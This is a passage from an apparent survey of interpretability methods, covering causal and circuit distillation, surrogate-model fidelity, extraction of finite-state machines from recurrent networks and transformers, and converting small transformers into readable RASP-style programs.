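| All three models, no swap | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Teacher after the swap | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Student that uses its depth unit | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Student with a memorised list | 50% | 49% | 1% |

The outputs and the hidden-state loss don't distinguish the two students on ordinary inputs. After the swap, the first student's divergence from the teacher is still zero, while the second's is 1.87.

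### Causal distillation

In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) turned this difference into a training loss called DIITO (distillation interchange intervention training objective). They argue that ordinary hidden-state matching may push a student to copy every aspect of the teacher's activations, regardless of its role in the computation. They want the student to be a causal abstraction of the teacher, a simpler model in which changing a part has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the teacher.

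The teacher was BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in missing words, and the students had three or six layers. The method works as follows:

1. **Align the layers.** The researcher assigns student layers to teacher layers. Wu and colleagues tried three alignments: one that pairs every student layer with a block of teacher layers, one that pairs only the middle layers, and one that pairs the student's early layers with late layers of the teacher.
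2. **Pair the inputs.** Each training step draws two texts at random, a source and a base.
3. **Record the activations.** Both models read the source. The program picks one aligned student layer and 30% of the word positions, and stores each model's activations there.
4. **Swap them in.** Both models read the base, with the stored activations overwriting their own at the chosen places.
5. **Compare the outputs.** The loss measures how far the student's predictions after the swap differ from the teacher's. Training then adjusts the student and leaves the teacher fixed.

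In Wu and colleagues' illustration, the base input is "I ate some ___", and some of its activations are replaced with activations from "The water ___ solid". After the swap, the teacher predicts "pizza" and the student predicts "salad", so training moves the student toward "pizza". Neither word has to be correct, because the loss only compares the two models. Each model receives activations that it produced itself, so the method needs no projection between the teacher's activations and the student's.

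Wu and colleagues added this loss to three standard ones, which train the student to predict missing words, match the teacher's output and match the teacher's last layer. They trained on about 100 million words or word pieces, far fewer than the 3.3 billion used for BERT itself, and averaged the results over 15 runs. For the six-layer student, perplexity fell from 15.69 with the standard losses to 13.45 with the best version of DIITO. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 75.8 to 77.1. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, exact matches rose from 70.2% to 72.0%. Pairing every layer gave the lowest perplexity.

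These gains are modest, and they come from small models of a kind that is now far behind. They measure how well the students performed language tasks, and the swaps may have helped just by giving the students more varied training. A direct test of causal abstraction would measure how often teacher and student still agree after a swap on new pairs of texts.

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, later used this loss to train a module that writes explanations for a fixed classifier of images and text. They treat copying the classifier's outputs and abstracting its causal structure as independent properties, and use a separate loss for each. At each step they swap a random 20% of the neurons in the classifier's final part, because swapping all of them would make the output depend on only one of the two inputs.

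### Matching selected attention heads

A researcher who already knows which parts of the teacher matter can train the student to match only those. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, did this with Llama 3 language models, using an 8-billion-parameter model as the teacher and 1- and 3-billion-parameter models as students. In one task, the model reads that the keys are in Box C and the phone is in Box A, then has to name the contents of Box C. Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved in this task.

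Wadhwa and colleagues disabled heads one at a time and paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal affected performance most similarly. This matching is rough because two equally important heads can compute different things. They then trained the heads in each pair to represent the same inputs as similar, using centred kernel alignment, a measure that needs no projection.

The 3-billion-parameter student began at 72% accuracy. Training the selected heads on the teacher's answers raised this to 77%, and adding the matching loss raised it to 82%, close to the teacher's 85%. Pairing the heads at random lowered accuracy to 63%. Matching whole layers gave 79%.

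They also checked whether the smaller student used its heads as the teacher does. For each head, they measured how much the output changed when they altered that head's contribution. Before training, the rank correlation between paired heads on this measure was 0.18. It rose to 0.27 after training on answers alone and to 0.55 with the matching loss. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the accuracy scores, though with a correlation of 0.55 the two models could still differ considerably. The method also needs a known circuit in the teacher, so it can't be the first step in discovering an unknown one.

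### How DistilGPT2 reorganises GPT-2

Without a loss on internal activations, students tend to rearrange the teacher's computation. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2026) compared GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) with its distilled version, DistilGPT2 (6 layers, 82 million parameters). DistilGPT2 was trained on GPT-2's outputs and ordinary text, without such a loss.

The main task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams measured performance by the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number given. They replaced the activations of each attention head or MLP with averages from scrambled inputs, and kept the components whose replacement lowered the score by at least 20%. They then compared attention patterns and activations to work out what each component did.

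| Role of the attention head | Effect of disabling it in GPT-2 | In DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated or related items | −28% | no counterpart found |
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves numbers to the final position | −42% | −73% |
| Finds the successor | −35% | −78% |

DistilGPT2 kept three of the four roles but depended much more on a single head for each. It also merged the work of GPT-2's tenth- and eleventh-layer MLPs into one MLP. Another GPT-2 MLP, which pushed the prediction toward repeating the last number, had no clear equivalent in DistilGPT2. A program read from DistilGPT2 could therefore describe the broad stages of GPT-2's method correctly but be wrong about how many components carry them out, or what happens when one fails.

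Because this kind of comparison is slow, Haskins and Adams propose a score that a computer can calculate. It matches each teacher component to the student component with the most similar activations and then averages over all the matched pairs:

A = average of S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity of the two components' activations. I_T and I_S are their influences on the task, measured by disabling each component and dividing the resulting effect by the largest such effect in the same model. For example, a pair with similarity 0.9 and influences of 1.0 and 0.6 contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

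On the number task, the score was 0.95 between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, 0.89 between BERT and its distilled version, and 0.98 between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a student half its size. It was 0.77 between GPT-2 and the distilled BERT, which are not teacher and student. Adding random noise to DistilGPT2's activations steadily lowered the score to about 0.2.

However, a high score doesn't mean that the student can do the task. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.94 on a version with number words and 0.92 on a task that required working out who received an object. GPT-2 solves both tasks, while DistilGPT2 on average prefers the wrong answer in each. One likely reason for the high scores is that the average weights every matched pair equally. Most components have little influence in either model, and a pair of similar but unimportant components scores almost 1. The score is useful for comparing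 students, but it can't replace examining the few components that matter.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

When the target is available only through its outputs, researchers sometimes study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured when this hope is justified. Their surrogates were existing models, with no training to imitate the targets. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on four benchmarks of reading and reasoning, and separated three kinds of agreement:

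- Prediction fidelity is observational. It compares the models' log-odds, which express how strongly each model prefers one answer to another.
- Attribution fidelity is causal. The researcher deletes a sentence or word from the input and compares how far each model's log-odds move.
- Mechanistic fidelity is structural. It compares internal quantities, such as attention weights or the change in the final hidden state after a deletion, and requires access to both models' internals.

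The first two need only the probabilities of a few output symbols, which some companies provide for their closed models. The table gives median r² values on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Here r² is the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear fit to the other model's values explains.

| Agreement between two models on | Deleting sentences | Deleting words |
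|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Direction of the internal change | 0.201 | 0.019 |

Models that agreed on the answer often disagreed about which parts of the passage supported it. The last two rows help to explain why. The effect of a deletion on the log-odds is

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

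where Δz is the change in the final hidden state and v is the direction that separates the two answers. Two models can react equally strongly to a deletion, but if the change points in different directions relative to v, their answers move differently. Attention was even less informative. It was the most similar quantity across models, yet one model's average attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions.

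Prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons, but Chlenski and colleagues show that part of this gap comes from pooling questions with different correct answers. Two models that are usually right will have correlated log-odds across such a pool, even if their confidence is unrelated among questions with the same answer. Among questions whose correct answer was yes and which both models got right, prediction fidelity fell to 0.214 and attribution fidelity rose to 0.559. Neither kind of agreement guarantees the other, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, reaches a similar conclusion about comparisons of outputs and of internal representations.

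An average can also hide cases where a surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage had most influenced GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words. The guess was right 47% of the time on the rest. A researcher could therefore use the surrogate's attributions to decide when to rely on it. All these tests involved choosing among fixed answers. A surrogate trained on the target might do better.

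### What each training signal supports

Each kind of match supports a different claim about the target, if it also holds on inputs not used in training. Suppose a researcher trains a transparent student to imitate a bracket network and finds a depth counter in the student.

| What the student matches | What the researcher can say about the target |
|---|---|
| Outputs | It responds to strings of this kind as a depth counter would. |
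| Outputs and hidden states | The matched layer also varies with depth in the way the student predicts. |
| Outputs after interchange interventions | Changing the matched part also changes the output as a change in depth would. |

The second claim depends on which of the student's units the projection uses. If it uses only the counter, the target's layer encodes the depth and little else. If it also uses other units, the match may have little to do with the counter. In either case, the target may encode the depth without using it to compute its output.

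The third claim is causal, but it covers only the parts the researcher aligned and the swaps they tried. It doesn't explain how the target computes the depth. A student aligned with a single layer could count brackets one at a time while the target computes every depth in parallel, and the two would still agree after every swap at that layer. To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher has to align earlier steps as well, or write out each program and run the interventions it predicts on the target.

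## Finite-state machines extracted from trained networks

If a recurrent network's hidden states fall into a few groups, and all the members of a group lead to the same later outputs, each group can serve as one state of a finite-state machine. A person can draw such a machine as a diagram and check it by hand, which makes it a natural candidate program for a recurrent network.

### Clustering hidden states

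Lee Giles and colleagues extracted machines in this way in the early 1990s. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the method in detail. They trained small networks to classify strings of 0s and 1s and noticed that the hidden states formed clusters, which tended to be well separated in networks that did well on new strings. Their algorithm divides the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals, so the space of hidden states has q^N regions. It then builds the machine:

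1. The region that contains the network's initial hidden state becomes the machine's starting state.
2. The algorithm feeds the network each possible symbol and notes which region the new hidden state falls in. This gives the machine's transitions.
3. Whenever the network enters a region for the first time, the algorithm adds a state and continues from the hidden state that got there first.
4. The search ends when no symbol leads to a new region.

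A machine state accepts if the network accepts at the hidden state that represents it. A standard procedure then merges states that behave identically. The search visits only regions the network reaches, which may be far fewer than q^N.

The result depends on q. Suppose a bracket network has a single hidden unit, with the value 0.1 at depth 0, 0.4 at depth 1, 0.6 at depth 2 and 0.9 once the string has broken a rule. The same network then yields three different machines:

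| q | What the partition merges | Extracted machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Depth 0 with depth 1, and depth 2 with rejection | Accepts every string without a closing bracket |
| 3 | Depth 1 with depth 2 | Accepts `(()` and rejects `(())` |
| 4 | Nothing | Correct depth counter |

Omlin and Giles look for the smallest q whose machine classifies the training strings correctly. In this example, a training set that includes `(` and `(()` would rule out the first two machines. But they aim to recover the language behind the training data, and a machine can correctly classify strings that the network misclassifies.

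### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that an extracted machine may reflect how the researcher partitioned the hidden states more than it reflects the network. By the standard definition, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Hidden states that are close together may not meet this definition. Kolen ran a network with three hidden units from 1,000 starting points, all within 0.01 of a common centre. By the seventh step they no longer all gave the same output, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the full range of states the network visits. However finely a researcher partitions the hidden states of such a network, some regions will contain states that lead to different outputs later. An algorithm that follows only the first hidden state to enter each region will miss these differences.

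The partition can even change what kind of machine seems necessary. Kolen imagines a point that moves around a circle at constant speed while an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is left or right of a line. The notes consist of runs of "right" followed by runs of "left" of almost the same length. Describing these matched runs for points of many different speeds requires a counter with no upper limit. If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, the same motion produces three matched runs, which belong to a still more complex class of languages.

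Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who wants only the machine and will throw the network away. It does matter to someone who wants to explain the network. Das and Mozer added a clustering step to training so that discrete states form as the network learns, but this doesn't help with a network that is already trained. On the theoretical side, Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language (one that some finite-state machine recognises) must organise its hidden states to correspond to that machine (recounted in Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026, *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*). But a finite set of test strings can't establish that a network has learned the language robustly.

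A more practical reply is to let the network's behaviour determine where one state ends and another begins.

### The L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a finite-state machine by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query proposes a machine and asks whether it is correct. If not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the machine classifies wrongly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used a trained network as the teacher in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*.

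L* records the answers in an observation table, a small part of the network's Hankel matrix, with beginnings as rows, endings as columns and 1 for acceptance. Beginnings with identical rows count as the same state. For a network that correctly recognises brackets up to depth two, the finished table looks like this:

| Beginning | Nothing added | Add `)` | Add `))` | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | Depth 0 |
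| `(` | 0 | 1 | 0 | Depth 1 |
| `((` | 0 | 0 | 1 | Depth 2 |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejection |
| `()` | 1 | 0 | 0 | Depth 0 |
| `(()` | 0 | 1 | 0 | Depth 1 |
| `(((` | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejection |
| `)(` | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejection |
| `))` | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejection |

L* starts with only the column for "nothing added". The network accepts the empty string and rejects `(` and `)`, so there are two kinds of row and the first hypothesis has two states, one accepting and one rejecting. To find the transitions from the rejecting state, L* adds one more bracket to `(`. The network rejects `((`, so an opening bracket keeps the machine in the rejecting state. It accepts `()`, so a closing bracket returns the machine to the accepting state. Since `)` has the same row as `(` at this stage, it also leads to the rejecting state, and a second `)` returns the machine to the accepting state, so the machine accepts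 `))`.

The network rejects `))`, so this string is a counterexample. L* uses it to add a column for the ending `)`. This column separates `(` from `)`, because the network accepts `()` but rejects `))`. The rows for `((` and `)` are still the same, so the second hypothesis has three states and treats any second level of nesting as an error.

This time the counterexample is `(())`, which the network accepts and the machine rejects. L* adds the column for `))`, which separates `((` from `)`. The third hypothesis is the depth counter, with four states. The table has 27 entries but only 19 different strings, because different pairs of beginning and ending can form the same string.

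The table's rank is still three, but L* counts distinct rows rather than independent ones, so the row of zeros also gets a state.

### Answering the equivalence query

A researcher can answer a membership query by running the network on the string, but can't answer an equivalence query this way because it concerns infinitely many strings. Random testing is one substitute, but it works poorly when the hypothesis and the network differ only on rare strings.

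Weiss and colleagues instead partition the hidden states, much as Omlin and Giles did, to build a second machine called the abstraction. A program explores the abstraction and the L* hypothesis in parallel, shortest strings first. If the network and the hypothesis classify a visited string differently, the program returns that string as a counterexample. It also checks whether any single region of hidden states corresponds to two different states of the hypothesis. If one does, either the hypothesis is wrong or the region is too large, and the network's classifications determine which.

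In the three-state hypothesis from the bracket example, `(` leads to the depth-1 state and `(()` leads to the error state. Suppose the network's hidden states after these two strings lie in the same region. The program then looks for an ending that the hypothesis accepts after one string but rejects after the other. It finds `)`, because the hypothesis accepts `()` and rejects `(())`. The network accepts both, so the hypothesis is wrong, and the program returns `(())` to L* as the counterexample.

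Now suppose that the hidden states after `(` and `((` share a region. With the ending `)` added, the hypothesis again tells the two apart, accepting `()` and rejecting `(()`. Here the network does too, so the region is too large. The program fits a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, to separate the new hidden state from the earlier ones. This adds exactly one region, and the exploration starts again.

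The search begins with a single region, so the two machines could agree too early. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer, cutting the space along the ten hidden units that differ most between the conflicting states to create up to 1,024 regions. They also give the program one accepted and one rejected string at the start to try as counterexamples.

This procedure partly answers Kolen. It separates two states in the final machine only when the network has given different answers to two actual strings with the same ending, which is the standard definition of different states. The partition only helps to find such strings. The evidence for treating two hidden states as the same is weaker, since it shows only that nobody has yet found an ending that separates them.

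### Errors that test sets missed

Weiss and colleagues tried the method on the Tomita languages, seven simple languages over 0 and 1 that serve as a standard benchmark. It recovered the correct machine for each network in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and in 36 cases the extraction ended with exactly the right machine. In one case it stopped too early, with a two-state machine that matched its network poorly. Omlin and Giles's partition did much worse on networks of this size. Even with only two intervals per unit, it had not produced a complete machine after 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished machines often had more than 60,000 states.

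A harder test used balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z, with no fixed limit on depth. Two networks learned to classify all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, with nesting up to depth 11. The extraction followed the same pattern as the worked example. Each hypothesis recognised brackets up to some depth, and each counterexample raised the limit by one. Weiss and colleagues compared their search for counterexamples with random sampling, allowing 400 seconds for each extraction:

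| Network | Search | Agreement on training strings | Depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

A GRU is a gated recurrent network similar to an LSTM. The second-to-last counterexample for the GRU was a string with unbalanced brackets that the network wrongly accepted. The extraction had found an error that the training strings had not revealed, and random sampling never found a similar one.

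Another LSTM learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted `25.net`, `2hs.net` and `5x.nem`, none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. But L* did not produce a usable machine. After about three minutes it proposed one with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings, and then ran out of time.

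Weiss and colleagues report that such cases were common. L* does not tolerate noise, so every irregular output from the network can force it to add states. When a method returns errors and an ever-growing machine, the result is still useful, because it indicates that the network has probably not learned the simple rule that its test score suggests.

### When a network forms finite states

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied why some networks end up with a small set of states and others do not. They trained recurrent networks on parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which a two-state machine can do. One network, trained on all strings of up to ten symbols and nothing longer, solved the task on strings of 10,000.

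A machine was extracted from the network after each pass through the data, with two strings treated as the same state only when their hidden states coincided. At first the machine grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string, which amounts to memorising the answers. When the training error approached zero, branches began to merge. Once enough had merged, every transition led to an existing state, so the machine was finite and specified the network's behaviour for strings of any length. Accuracy rose suddenly at all lengths at once.

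Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings require the same outputs from then on, and the network already answers correctly after one of them. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs, so moving the other hidden state closer to the first also corrects its answers. Training can therefore pull the two states together until they coincide. The mathematical model predicts that this happens only if the two strings agree on all later outputs in the training data and are long enough, there is enough data, and the initial weights are small. In the experiments, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every later output. With too little data or large initial weights, the network kept its tree and did no better than chance on long strings.

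This is good evidence that finite states can be a real feature of a network and not just of the researcher's partition. It also shows that these states depend on how the network was trained. Even the successful network had many more states than it needed, because some equivalent states never merged. A standard minimisation procedure reduced them to the expected two, so the small machine describes what the network computes but not its internal redundancy.

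### From states to Python

A table of states can be correct but hard to read. MIPS, a method by Michaud and colleagues, also searches for formulas that generate the table.

MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task with perfect test accuracy. It then simplifies the network's weights without changing its outputs. As the linear example with the matrix Q showed, the same function can have many hidden representations, and most of them are untidy. For a network that adds the last five numbers in its input, the program extracted without this step contained constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

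The next step turns clusters of hidden states into whole numbers or bits. An integer autoencoder looks for a regular grid that passes through the clusters, so that each hidden state has the form

h = Ak + b

where k is a list of integers, A gives the directions and spacing of the grid, and b is its offset. In one dimension, Michaud and colleagues give the example of clusters at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so with A = 1.5 and b = 0.2 the clusters stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the hidden states represent bits instead, MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to the clusters and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program.

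The network is now a finite-state machine whose states are labeled with numbers, and lookup tables give its transitions and outputs. MIPS replaces these tables with formulas found by symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data exactly. It tries linear formulas first for integers, then searches combinations of simple operations. Finally, it inserts the formulas into a Python loop.

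For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which stand for two bits. The central lines of the resulting program were:

```python
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the current digits of the two numbers, `b` is the digit carried from the previous step, and `a` is the output. The symbol `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program does ordinary column addition. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a tool for verifying software, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which is the kind of proof Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind.

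MIPS failed on 30 of its 62 tasks, including checking whether the brackets so far were balanced, finding the largest number so far, and adding numbers in each of the five non-binary bases tested. There were two main causes. In some networks, noise and nonlinear distortion put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no simple formula fit it. Other networks seemed to use continuous quantities that don't form a grid, as in the tasks of finding the most frequent number.

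Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, which wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is now only of historical interest, because language models have become far better at programming. GPT-4 Turbo also never saw the recurrent networks, so its programs were solutions to the tasks rather than hypotheses about how the networks solved them.

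MIPS reads its programs from hidden states, but it also selects which networks to use, favoring the smallest, and excludes tasks that no network learned perfectly. Its success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would work on a network someone else had trained for another purpose.

### Transducers from real language data

Most of these experiments used artificial languages. Ginn and colleagues applied state clustering to natural languages to produce finite-state transducers, which write output as they read input. One task was to turn a dictionary form such as "run", with grammatical labels for person, number and tense, into "runs".

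They trained a simple recurrent network to predict the output for each input symbol, with a penalty that encouraged its hidden states to form stable clusters. They avoided LSTMs and GRUs, whose more complex memory makes extraction harder. They then clustered the hidden states and used the most common transitions between clusters as the transducer's transitions. If a cluster led to conflicting outputs or destinations on the same symbol, a classifier split it, much as in Weiss and colleagues' method.

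On word forms, the extracted transducers' accuracy ranged from 38.3% to 99.3% depending on the language. In Cebuano, the extracted transducer reached 86.5%, the same as one an expert wrote by hand, whereas an older algorithm that learns directly from examples reached 13.5%. But the extracted transducer had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30, so the handwritten one would be much easier to understand.

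The method did worse at converting spelling to pronunciation, with accuracy between 5.7% and 59.8%. In English, for instance, the sound of "c" in "cat" and "cent" depends on the next letter, which a network processing the word from left to right has not yet received. All these figures measure how often the machines gave the correct answers, so they show that clustering can produce useful machines from noisy data, but not how closely the machines match the networks' outputs.

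### Transformers

A transformer does not pass a hidden state from one symbol to the next, so it is less obvious what a machine state should correspond to. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the activations just before the output layer. The transformer computes these afresh for every prefix of a string, and two prefixes belong to the same state if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. The machine therefore describes which state the transformer reaches, but not how the transformer computes that state.

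Weiss and colleagues' procedure has been extended to Moore machines, in which every state carries an output label that can be more than "accept" or "reject". This makes it possible to study networks that predict the next symbol, because a state's label can list which symbols may follow. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici had earlier extracted such machines from a recurrent network trained to predict language, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*.

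Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers on several languages, including brackets up to depth two. For this language, the extraction recovered exactly the correct machine in all three runs, in about a quarter of a second. Yet on test strings of 100 symbols, the transformers made their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average, although they classified the last ten positions perfectly. On parity, the transformers had not learned to handle long strings and were right at only 45.8% of the last ten positions, but the extraction still returned the perfect machine in two of three runs. The extraction had compared the machine and the transformer only on short strings, where they agreed.

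In other cases, the extracted machines helped explain the transformers' mistakes. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings, some of them never learned a rejecting state. For the language of strings made up entirely of 1s, the transformers got none of the last ten test positions right. The machines extracted from them also lacked the rejecting state and reproduced their answers perfectly.

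Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to match a transformer's outputs and its final internal representation, then applied L* to the recurrent network. For brackets up to depth four, the extracted machine agreed with the transformer on 95.4% of strings. For languages that the transformer had learned poorly, the machines were less accurate and had about 30 states, where fewer than ten would normally be enough. Zhang and colleagues take the extra states as a sign that the transformer had memorised particular sequences. However, the extra states are weak evidence of memorisation because L* also adds states in response to noise.

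Adriaensen and Maene object that the intermediate recurrent network is unnecessary and that the machine's states correspond to that network's hidden states, not to the transformer's. Zhang and colleagues' parity results support this concern. The recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 49.9% of strings, while the machine extracted from it agreed on 99.6%. The recurrent network was not a faithful copy of the transformer, so faithful copying can't explain the machine's high agreement.

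Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, offer a mathematical route for a one-layer transformer without an MLP. An attention head's output is a weighted average, and a program can compute any weighted average one item at a time by keeping two running totals:

Nₜ = Nₜ₋₁ + vₜ exp(q·kₜ)

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ + exp(q·kₜ)

Here q is the query at the final position, kₜ and vₜ are the key and value at position t, and N/D is the head's output. Attention can therefore be computed recurrently. The query depends on the last symbol, so unless that symbol is given in advance, a program would have to keep a separate N and D for each possible last symbol.

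The totals can take infinitely many values, so this is not yet a finite machine. To get one, Agarwal and colleagues fill in a Hankel matrix for all beginnings and endings up to a chosen length, approximate it by a low-rank matrix, and convert the result into a weighted automaton. If the approximation is exact, the automaton is exact up to that length. Otherwise they can bound its error. But the matrix grows exponentially with the chosen length. It has 2,047 rows for two bracket symbols and a length of ten, and about 125 trillion for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of three. Agarwal and colleagues have not applied the method to a real transformer.

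Van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of hidden states in a transformer trained on subtraction with remainders, though its attention patterns did merge. Finite-state machines may describe transformers less naturally than they do recurrent networks, which is one motive for RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's.

### Limits of finite-state machines

No finite-state machine can count without an upper limit. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learn to process languages that no such machine can process. Extraction from such a network produces a series of machines, each correct to a greater depth than the last, as in Weiss and colleagues' bracket experiment. A person looking at the series may well guess that the network is counting, but L* will never produce a counter. On a real computer the counting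 must eventually fail, because the hidden state has finite precision, but a short program with a counter and a stated range would still explain the network better than an enormous table of states.

Machines can also become too large even when the nesting depth is limited. With several types of bracket, a machine needs a separate state for every possible list of open brackets. For 20 types and a depth of at most three, that is 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 states, plus one for rejection. A program with a stack handles the same language in a few lines. A researcher given only the state table would have to discover the stack themselves. MIPS automates that step for arithmetic, but nobody has automated it for most tasks.

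A large vocabulary makes the problem worse, because L* must test every symbol from every state. Weiss and colleagues' largest alphabet had 38 symbols. With a vocabulary of 50,000, even a four-state machine has 200,000 transitions. Grouping symbols that seem to behave alike would reduce that number, but their similarity would be another assumption to test.

Finally, the equivalence check is incomplete. Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the hypothesis and the abstraction doesn't guarantee agreement with the network, and the parity transformers confirm this. A complete check is possible if a researcher knows an upper limit on the network's number of states. If two machines with m and n states differ, they must differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. If a bracket network had no more than ten states, testing the four-state depth counter on all 8,191 strings of up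 to 12 brackets would show whether the two are equivalent. For most recurrent networks, the only guaranteed limit comes from the precision of the hidden state and is astronomically large. The researcher therefore needs separate evidence that the real number is small, such as merged hidden states found with van Rossem and Saxe's method.

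## Turning small transformers into readable programs

In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. They had earlier used L* to extract automata from recurrent networks. RASP can describe how a transformer computes its answer, which a table of states can't.

### RASP and Tracr

A RASP program works on whole sequences and holds one value for each position. It has three kinds of operation:

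- Select compares a query at each position with a key at every position and returns a table of yes-or-no answers. This table corresponds to an attention pattern.
- Aggregate averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head does.
- Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does.

Three lines in this style are enough to find the most frequent character in a string:

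```python
everywhere = select(token, token, lambda key, query: True)
shares = aggregate(everywhere, token)
answer = largest(shares)
```

Here `token` represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that character's slot. The first line selects every position. The second averages the lists, which gives each character's share of the string, and the third picks the character with the largest share. For `abbc` the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%, so the answer is `b`. The program needs no loop and works for strings of any length.

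Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, converts RASP programs into transformer weights, giving researchers networks whose algorithm they already know. In 2024 Thurnherr and Riesen trained a neural decompiler to recover RASP code from these weights. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, while the components of an ordinary trained transformer often write to the same part, so success with compiled networks is weak evidence that a decompiler would work on trained ones.

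To get around this problem, researchers have either restricted a transformer during training so that they can always convert it to code, or trained an ordinary transformer and rewritten it as code afterwards.

### Transformers that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, took the first approach. Their networks, called Transformer Programs, obey several restrictions:

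- The residual stream is a list of named variables. It starts with the symbol and its position, and each component appends its output as a new variable instead of adding it to the others.
- An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned rule pairs each query value with exactly one key value, such as "at position 5, look at position 4". The head copies the value from the nearest match, or from the start of the string if there is none.
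- Some heads count matches instead of copying a value.
- An MLP reads two variables and returns one, so a lookup table describes it completely.

A final classifier adds up how much each variable favours each possible answer. Its weights remain ordinary decimal numbers.

Gradient descent can't adjust a choice such as "read variable 3" by a small amount. Friedman and colleagues therefore store probabilities for the options in each choice and draw samples with Gumbel-Softmax. Each sample blends several options at a high temperature and approaches a single option as the temperature falls. After training, they keep the most probable option for each choice, and a fixed procedure converts the result into Python.

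For example, in one program for strings with two types of bracket, an attention head copies the previous symbol to each position. An MLP reads the current and previous symbols and returns the value 13 if a closing bracket directly follows an opening bracket of the wrong type, as in `(}`. A head in the next layer searches for a 13 and carries the error to other positions.

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had used to illustrate RASP. The best programs scored above 99% on five of them, including the bracket tasks, with 99.3% for one type of bracket and 99.1% for two. The hardest task was listing the distinct symbols in a string from most to least frequent, where the best program scored 75.7%. The inputs were short, with at most 16 symbols for the bracket tasks and eight for the others. Accuracy fell for longer inputs and larger vocabularies,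 and in the most difficult setting the programs scored more than 50 percentage points below standard transformers.

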